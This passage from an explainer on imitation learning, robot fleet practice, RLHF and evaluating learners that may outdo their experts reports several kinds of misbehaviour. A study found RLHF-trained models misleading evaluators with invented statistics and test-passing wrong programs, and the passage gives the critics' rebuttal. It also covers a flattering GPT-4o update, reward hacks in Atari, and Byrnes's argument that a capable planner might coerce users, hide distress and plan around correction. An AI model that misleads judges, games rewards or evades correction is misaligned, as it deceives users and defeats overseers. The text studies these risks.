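A second invented example shows why asking for "positive" actions improves the policy. Suppose the robot grips the cup carefully 30% of the time and hastily 70% of the time. Careful grips earn a positive mark in 80% of cases and hasty ones in 20%. Careful grips therefore make up 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, of the positive stretches. A policy trained to imitate those stretches grips carefully about twice as often as before. This method uses only supervised learning, which is easier to run on very large networks than ordinary reinforcement learning.

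The bad actions remain useful because the policy learns from them what the negative mark means. Methods that give bad actions little weight in training lose most of this information. On the laundry task, RECAP completed far more work per hour than two standard alternatives trained on the same data. The team restarts training from the original pre-trained model in each round, because the policy could drift over several rounds if training continued from the latest version.

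### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues measured success rates and *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour. On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate compared with a policy whose final stage of training used only the demonstrations. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry. In longer runs, robots made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours.

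Two experiments used no corrections. In one, four robots folding T-shirts and shorts made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and their throughput rose by 50%. In the other, the policy often folded a shirt with the collar facing down at first, but after two rounds of 600 attempts it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. So practice with success labels alone can remove a specific fault, at least when the policy already gets the task right some of the time.

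Box assembly needed more data. Each of its two rounds used 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. Throughput fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second, so a designer who stopped after one round would have concluded that the method didn't work.

RECAP still depends on people to label attempts, step in and reset the scene. It also explores very little, since the robot finds new solutions only through random variation in its own actions or by seeing a correction. If the demonstrations start the policy on a poor approach that usually works, RECAP will probably make the robot faster at that approach without finding a better one.

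### When the corrections are poor

Marking every correction as positive assumes that the expert always does the right thing, which is hard to do when steering a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. In *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, even skilled operators hesitated or pulled the robot's hands back just after taking over. HG-DAgger, which copied these movements, did worse on both test tasks than a policy trained on demonstrations alone.

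ROVE therefore treats the first part of each takeover, before the operator makes real progress, as a failure. It also trains the value function to give more weight to the better results in the data. Suppose half the attempts from a certain position need 100 more steps and half need 200. An ordinary value function predicts the average, 150. If training gives nine times as much weight to errors on the better attempts, the prediction is 110. The value then reflects what a good recovery can achieve, so a clumsy one gets a negative score. Over three rounds of practice and corrections, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster.

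*Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) gets the marks in a simpler way. When the policy makes a mistake, the operator takes the robot back to an earlier point and does that part again. The program keeps both versions, marks the operator's positive and the policy's negative, and needs no value function. A policy trained on these pairs succeeded in plugging in an Ethernet cable 70% of the time, more often than policies trained by HG-DAgger or RECAP on the same data. This result covers only one task, and the approach works only where the operator can undo the mistake, which excludes mistakes such as spilling coffee.

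### A fleet of 96 robots

Yu and colleagues asked whether robots could keep improving with no further expert actions at all. They used AgiBot G2 robots, which have two arms, on five tabletop tasks. Experts supplied the start. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations gave an average success rate of 36.3%, and takeovers by operators across several robots raised it to 81.0%. From then on, the robots learned only from their own attempts, with a method called FERT:

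1. All the robots attempt the task with a shared policy, and operators label each attempt a success or a failure.
2. Successful attempts go into a shared store. The policy never copies actions from failed ones.
3. For each failure, the program takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end and finds the ten most similar stretches in the store, comparing camera images and joint positions.
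4. Those stretches, with an extra second on either side, come up more often in training. This priority fades unless similar failures keep occurring.
5. The policy trains by behaviour cloning on the store, and the robots regularly receive the latest version.

When one robot fails to close the lid of a box, the whole fleet practises closing lids, using examples from robots that succeeded.

Copying one's own successes is closely related to reinforcement learning, which also strengthens the actions in successful runs if success earns 1 and failure 0. Yu and colleagues prove that concentrating on the stages that fail most should speed up learning. In their simplified model, the benefit of practising a stage grows with the square of its failure rate, so a stage that fails 20% of the time should get 16 times as much practice as one that fails 5%. The proof covers one small update to a policy whose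 stages don't affect one another, so the experiments are better evidence.

Yu and colleagues tested each policy 120 times on two robots of the same model, neither of which had been used to collect training data. The RECAP results in the table come from their own version of the method.

| Task | Robots in the fleet | Expert-trained start | RLT, one robot | RECAP | Fleet learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
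| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 88.3% | 91.7% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 75.8% | 82.5% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 80.8% | 85.0% | 93.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 98.3% |

The gain on flowers is one more success in 120 trials and could easily be chance. The other gains are too large for that. The gain on phone packaging is the most impressive, because the robot has to put five items in a box and close it. This takes two to three minutes, so errors have time to build up. Operators controlling the robots by hand succeeded in only 75% of their attempts, so more human demonstrations would probably not have got the policy to 98%.

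### Small fleets got worse

In all five tasks, the success rate fell after training with the smallest fleet. For phone packaging, it started at 79.2% and was 50.8% after training with 4 robots, 70.8% with 8, 86.7% with 16 and 92.5% with 32. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet's successes don't cover enough of the ways the policy fails. Each robot collected data for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger fleets did better because they had more robots or more attempts. Four robots practising for several weeks might do as well as a larger fleet.

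What the robots practised mattered as much as how many robots there were. With 16 robots, success at phone packaging was 86.7% with the full method but only 64.2% when the policy trained on all successes equally, which is worse than before training. Success also fell to 57.5% without the extra second on either side of each stretch, and to 75.0% when the robots were sent a new policy five times as often. A team that copies the method without tuning it could therefore make its robots worse, and should keep the starting policy until the new one has passed its tests.

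### The work that people still do

Fleet learning removes the need for experts to steer the robots, but people still judge every attempt and prepare the next one. In one working day, operators labelled 9,834 attempts by the 96 robots to package a phone, put the items back after each one and watched for danger. Outside the lunch break, an average of only 65 robots were working at a time. Faults took up 1.3% of the robots' time, so most of the waiting came from resets and other pauses.

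Labelling attempts and resetting the scene take less skill than guiding two robot arms through a delicate task, and more people can share the work, but it grows in proportion to the number of attempts. A camera that recognises a closed box could do some of the labelling, but the policy might then learn to close boxes with an item missing. Resetting the scene is harder to automate, although some tasks undo one another, so a robot that can unpack a phone could prepare the next attempt at packing one.

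### How fair is the comparison with RECAP?

On average, fleet learning beat RECAP by 11.5 percentage points, but Yu and colleagues changed RECAP in several ways when they re-implemented it. They ran one round of improvement, whereas the original team ran two on box assembly, where throughput fell after the first. They trained a separate value function for each task, without the original's broad pre-training. Their policy had not been trained on positive and negative marks before this stage, while the original learned to use them during pre-training.

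The amounts of data differed even more. For phone packaging, RECAP had 458 new attempts and 978 older ones that included human corrections, while the fleet made more than 20 times as many new attempts. At the fleet's average of about 102 attempts per robot, four robots would make roughly 410, close to RECAP's 458. Fleet learning with four robots reached only 50.8%, against 75.0% for RECAP. RLT reached 85.0% after about 40 attempts on one robot, with an operator in control roughly 40% of the time.

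These figures come from different set-ups, and the estimate for four robots is rough, but they suggest that the best method depends on how many robots a team has. With one or a few robots, corrections are worth the expert's time, because each one supplies an action that the robot might need hundreds of attempts to find. When dozens of robots do the same job, the fleet's records usually contain a solution already, and the expert's time is better spent deciding what counts as success.

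## Judging a learner that may surpass its experts

The robots that learned from one another's successes came to package phones more reliably than the people who steered them by hand. This improvement was easy to see because anyone can check whether a phone is in its box. It is harder to tell whether a learner has surpassed its experts at giving medical advice or writing legal briefs, since its judges may understand the case less well than it does.

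### How a learner can beat its teachers

One way a learner can surpass its teachers is by averaging out their mistakes. Suppose three doctors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 34%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44%), which comes to 78%. With seven doctors it is 87%. If the doctors all make the same mistakes, the majority stays at 70% however many there are.

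Real experts fall in between. Suppose each doctor is still right 70% of the time overall, but an outdated textbook makes them all wrong on the same 20% of questions, and their errors on the rest are independent. A majority of three is then right only 77% of the time, and adding more doctors can't raise that above 80%.

A cloned policy can do this averaging without an explicit vote. If it has learned how often players choose each move, it can follow the majority by always taking the most probable one. Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess in *Transcendence* (2024). A network trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 played at about 1,500 when it nearly always took its most probable move. A network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, perhaps because their mistakes were less varied.

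A learner can also combine the strengths of several experts, as it did in the grid world where each of 20 demonstrators knew a different shortcut. In 2007 Umar Syed and Robert Schapire proved that a learner can sometimes be certain of beating even a single expert without knowing exactly what she values. The learner needs to know which features are good and which are bad. It then looks for the policy with the largest lead over hers under the least favourable feature weights.

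Suppose a mediocre driver averages 0.7 on progress and 0.15 on lane crossings. The learner has the same two policies as before, a fast one (1.0 and 0.2) and a cautious one (0.6 and 0.0). If it drives fast on 5 trips in 12, it averages 0.77 on progress and 0.08 on lane crossings. It beats the driver by 0.07 on both measures, so it is better however the two are weighted. If the driver had averaged 0.8 and 0.1, no mixture would have beaten her on both, and the learner could only have matched her.

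### Extending a ranking beyond its best example

Syed and Schapire's method needs features that a designer has chosen by hand, and it has to know whether each one is good or bad. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, replaced both requirements with a ranking. Their method, T-REX, takes a set of poor demonstrations in order from worst to best:

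1. Pick two demonstrations, and cut a short stretch from each.
2. Train a network to give a higher total reward to the stretch from the better demonstration, using the Bradley-Terry loss.
3. Repeat for thousands of pairs.
4. Train a new policy on the resulting reward by reinforcement learning.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that makes the demonstrator look nearly optimal, so a policy trained on that reward tends to reproduce the demonstrator's faults. T-REX learns a reward that increases from the worst demonstration to the best, and a policy trained on it can then score higher than any of the demonstrations. The ranking also rules out a constant reward, which would score all the demonstrations alike.

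| Atari game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best of its 12 demonstrations in seven of eight games and more than doubled its score in four. These figures somewhat overstate T-REX's typical performance, because each comes from the best of three training runs. The demonstrations also came from partly trained programs and were ranked by true score. When paid workers ranked the same demonstrations from videos, they ordered only 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games. With demonstrations from human novices, it beat the best human in three of five games.

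A ranking doesn't show how far a trend continues. If a doctor ranks replies of 100, 200 and 300 words from worst to best, a reward for length fits her ranking perfectly but would score a 3,000-word reply higher still. In Pong, the learned reward similarly came to favour long games over winning ones. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted the true score badly, and the policy did well because it found a repeatable trick for luring an enemy off the edge. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that the learner understood what the demonstrator wanted.

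The learner can also stop relying on experts and learn from results. Silver and Sutton (2025) recount in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand proofs by mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. In both cases a program could check the result, so it didn't matter whether an expert would have approved of the steps leading to it.

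### When wrong answers become more convincing

Without such a check, training on human approval may teach a learner to look right even when it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning, with rewards that imitated human judgement, to train two models. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the story, or ten minutes to judge a program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

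| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, people's verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The trained models supported their wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs as on those from before training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

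However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems in the code for the story task. The training program cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

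They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign of reward hacking. They attribute the original hacking entirely to the missing text, but their control run doesn't support this. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but the hacking didn't return. The missing text probably explains why the original model couldn't become accurate, but the hacking may have stopped because of the newer model or the added reasoning.

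*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They say that many companies cut long inputs in the same way, and that they withheld the story to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. That situation is reasonable to study, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and didn't mention withholding the story.

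Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people under time pressure accept well-argued wrong answers still stands. The evidence that ordinary training produces such answers is now much weaker for stories. The evidence is somewhat stronger for programs, where the cuts affected about 30% of the problems and the critics doubt that the cuts explain most of the effect.

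The critics also accept that training on approval can reward a model for misleading people, and say this has happened in products that learned from users' reactions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The easiest precaution is to give every judge, human or machine, the evidence needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the evidence is too long to read, the judge needs help finding the relevant part. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested one kind of help in 2024, also with questions about stories. Two language models argued for opposite answers and quoted passages from the story, and a program checked the quotes against the text. People who had not read the story picked the right answer 88% of the time with this help, compared with 60% without it.

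### Weak teachers and strong students

Researchers can't yet observe people supervising a system that is better than they are at everything, so Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI built a small-scale imitation of the problem. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a weak language model labelled examples, and a much stronger one learned from those labels, mistakes included. They measured the result by

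share of the gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% right, the student gets 84%, and the same student would have reached 90% with correct labels, the student has recovered 24 of the 30 percentage points between 60% and 90%, or 80% of the gap. A student that only copied its teacher would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

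Students usually did better than their teachers, presumably because the strong model could already do the tasks and the labels mainly specified which task to do. On language tasks with the weakest teacher and the strongest student, ordinary fine-tuning recovered about 25% of the gap. This rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded the student for giving its own confident answers even when they differed from the teacher's labels. The result for reward models was discouraging, since ordinary fine-tuning recovered only about 10% of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answer people prefer.

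In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models without human labels. Their program searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two contradict each other. Training on these labels matched training on correct ones in tests of mathematics and truthfulness, and it beat training on labels from crowd workers. The method failed when the target was an arbitrary personal preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the model made that preference stand out.

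The researchers could measure success in both experiments only because they had the correct answers. A model's labels can also be consistent but wrong, just as doctors who have all read the same outdated textbook can make the same mistake. These results, along with those from reward models that judged harder mathematics than people had labelled, make it more plausible that imperfect supervision can bring out abilities the supervisor lacks. But they don't provide a way to tell whether the student or the supervisor is right on a new problem.

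### Replacing judgement with measured outcomes

Silver and Sutton draw the more radical conclusion that a learner should be rewarded for the consequences of its actions, not for an expert's rating of them. They call it *prejudgement* when an expert rates an answer before anyone has acted on it, and argue that this limits the learner, which can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. Under their proposal, a cook's assistant would learn from whether people enjoyed the cake rather than from an expert's opinion of the recipe, and a language tutor would learn from exam results. Sutton co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build programs that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

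No single measurement captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose learning how to combine several. If a user asks to get fitter, a network might compute a reward from her heart rate, sleep and step count. The system would then adjust the combination according to how satisfied she says she is. A small amount of human feedback could thus guide a large amount of learning from measurements, and correct a badly chosen reward before it did much harm.

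Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning systems, replied that choosing among combinations doesn't help if every combination is dangerous. A sufficiently capable planner with a reward for fitness would earn the most reward by forcing the user to exercise, and a penalty for signs of distress would give it a reason to hide or suppress them. He accepts that designers can fix such faults in current systems by changing the reward and retraining, but he expects this to fail once a system can foresee the correction and plan around it. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger but also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

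The disagreement is mainly about whether people can still correct the reward once the learner is much more capable than they are. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that long-running autonomous systems offer fewer chances to intervene, and that their method doesn't guarantee a reward that matches what people want. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists but that nobody has found it. His argument concerns future systems that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, so the good behaviour of today's language models, which comes largely from imitating people, is weak evidence against it. But no experiment has yet tested his prediction at the level of ability he describes. The fault he identifies in the proposal is still real, because user feedback can repair a reward only while the feedback is honest and someone acts on it.

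Important outcomes can also be rare, which makes them hard to measure. Suppose good fever advice leads to complications in 1 child in 1,000 and bad advice in 2 in 1,000. A trial would need about 23,500 families for each version of the chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but a doctor could spot the bad advice by reading it. For such questions, it makes sense to use the experts' standard to train the learner and to check that standard against outcomes from time to time.

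### Assistants that stay unsure of the aim

In an *assistance game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person and a machine share one reward that only the person knows. The machine has to learn the reward from what the person does, and it has a reason to ask when it is unsure.

The cart that finds oil in the short aisle can average at most 6 points if it doesn't ask whether the oil is harmless. If it asks, it can take the short aisle for 8 points when the oil is harmless (a 90% chance) and the long aisle for 4 when it isn't, which averages 7.6. It should therefore ask whenever the penalty for asking is less than 1.6 points. Once the cart is 99% sure the oil is harmless, asking raises its average by only 0.16 points, and a machine that is certain of its aim has no reason to ask, even when it is wrong.

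These calculations become very hard in realistic settings, and for years researchers solved only tiny examples. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, handled a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant watches a person build without knowing the design. A network predicts the person's next actions and the reward, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible plans, much as AlphaZero searches through moves. It did better than imitation learning and reinforcement learning that doesn't plan ahead. In a study with people, it significantly reduced how many actions they needed to finish a building.

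An assistant of this kind depends on its model of a person who may still be finding out what she likes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, worked out what an observer can learn from such a person. They first assume only that her average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. In the simplest case, the observer can do almost as well as she does by predicting that her best option is the one she chose last. If she loses 12 points over 100 films while discovering that she likes thrillers, the observer loses at most 13.

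They also prove that, under this assumption, no method can reliably work out how much better one option is than another. The observer learns that she likes thrillers best, but not whether a comedy would be nearly as good when no thriller is available. If she instead keeps choosing at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × reward), how often she picks each option reveals the differences. To do better than repeat her last choice, an assistant therefore has to know how she makes mistakes, or ask her.

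### Judging a finished system

Suppose the medical chatbot has finished training and may now be better than some of the doctors who taught it. The designer can judge it as follows:

1. Choose the test cases before anyone sees the chatbot's replies, and mark those that differ from anything in training.
2. Have practising doctors answer the same cases.
3. Ask doctors who supplied no training data to compare the replies, in random order and the same layout, without telling them who wrote which.
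4. Have other people check the factual statements in each reply against reliable sources.
5. Compare the advice with what later happened to the patients.
6. Report the unfamiliar cases and the most serious mistakes separately.

The approval of doctors who helped to train the chatbot partly measures how well it learned their preferences. An automatic judge, such as the one that compared RARO's poems with the originals, is a poor substitute because policies can learn to fool several such judges at once.

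The best-known blind comparison of professional work is *GDPval* (2025), by Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's output with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

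The rise is too large to be chance, but it doesn't mean that a model could do 83% of a professional's job. The figures count ties as successes, OpenAI reported the results for its own models, and each task came with full instructions. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, used 240 complete freelance projects, and the best system at the time finished 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept. The two tests came from the same autumn but gave very different impressions of how close models were to replacing experts. Models have improved since then.

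GDPval's graders also agreed with one another only 71% of the time. A comparison can't show whether they noticed the mistakes, but the separate check of facts can. If doctors prefer replies that contain a false statement as often as they prefer accurate ones, their preference is poor evidence that the chatbot is right. The designer can test this directly by adding a few replies with known errors.

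Real outcomes are the best evidence when the chatbot and the doctors disagree, because they don't depend on who sounds more convincing. Instead of waiting for new outcomes, the designer can sometimes use old cases in which a later test or operation settled the diagnosis. She gives the chatbot and the doctors only what was known at the start, then scores both against the result. The cases must not appear in the chatbot's training data. This works for diagnoses but less well for treatments, since nobody knows what would have happened to the same patient under different advice.

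These invented results for 400 cases show why the unfamiliar ones need their own score:

| | Familiar cases (320) | Unfamiliar cases (80) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors prefer the chatbot's reply to a colleague's | 60% | 35% | 55% |
| The chatbot's reply contains a false statement | 5% | 15% | 7% |

The chatbot is clearly better than a doctor on familiar cases and clearly worse on the others, even with a margin of error of about 10 points for 80 cases. The overall figures don't show this difference and suggest only that the chatbot is slightly better. The designer could let it answer the familiar questions and pass the rest to a doctor, if it can tell them apart. The designer would need to test that ability separately, because a chatbot that fails to notice an unfamiliar case will answer it just as confidently.
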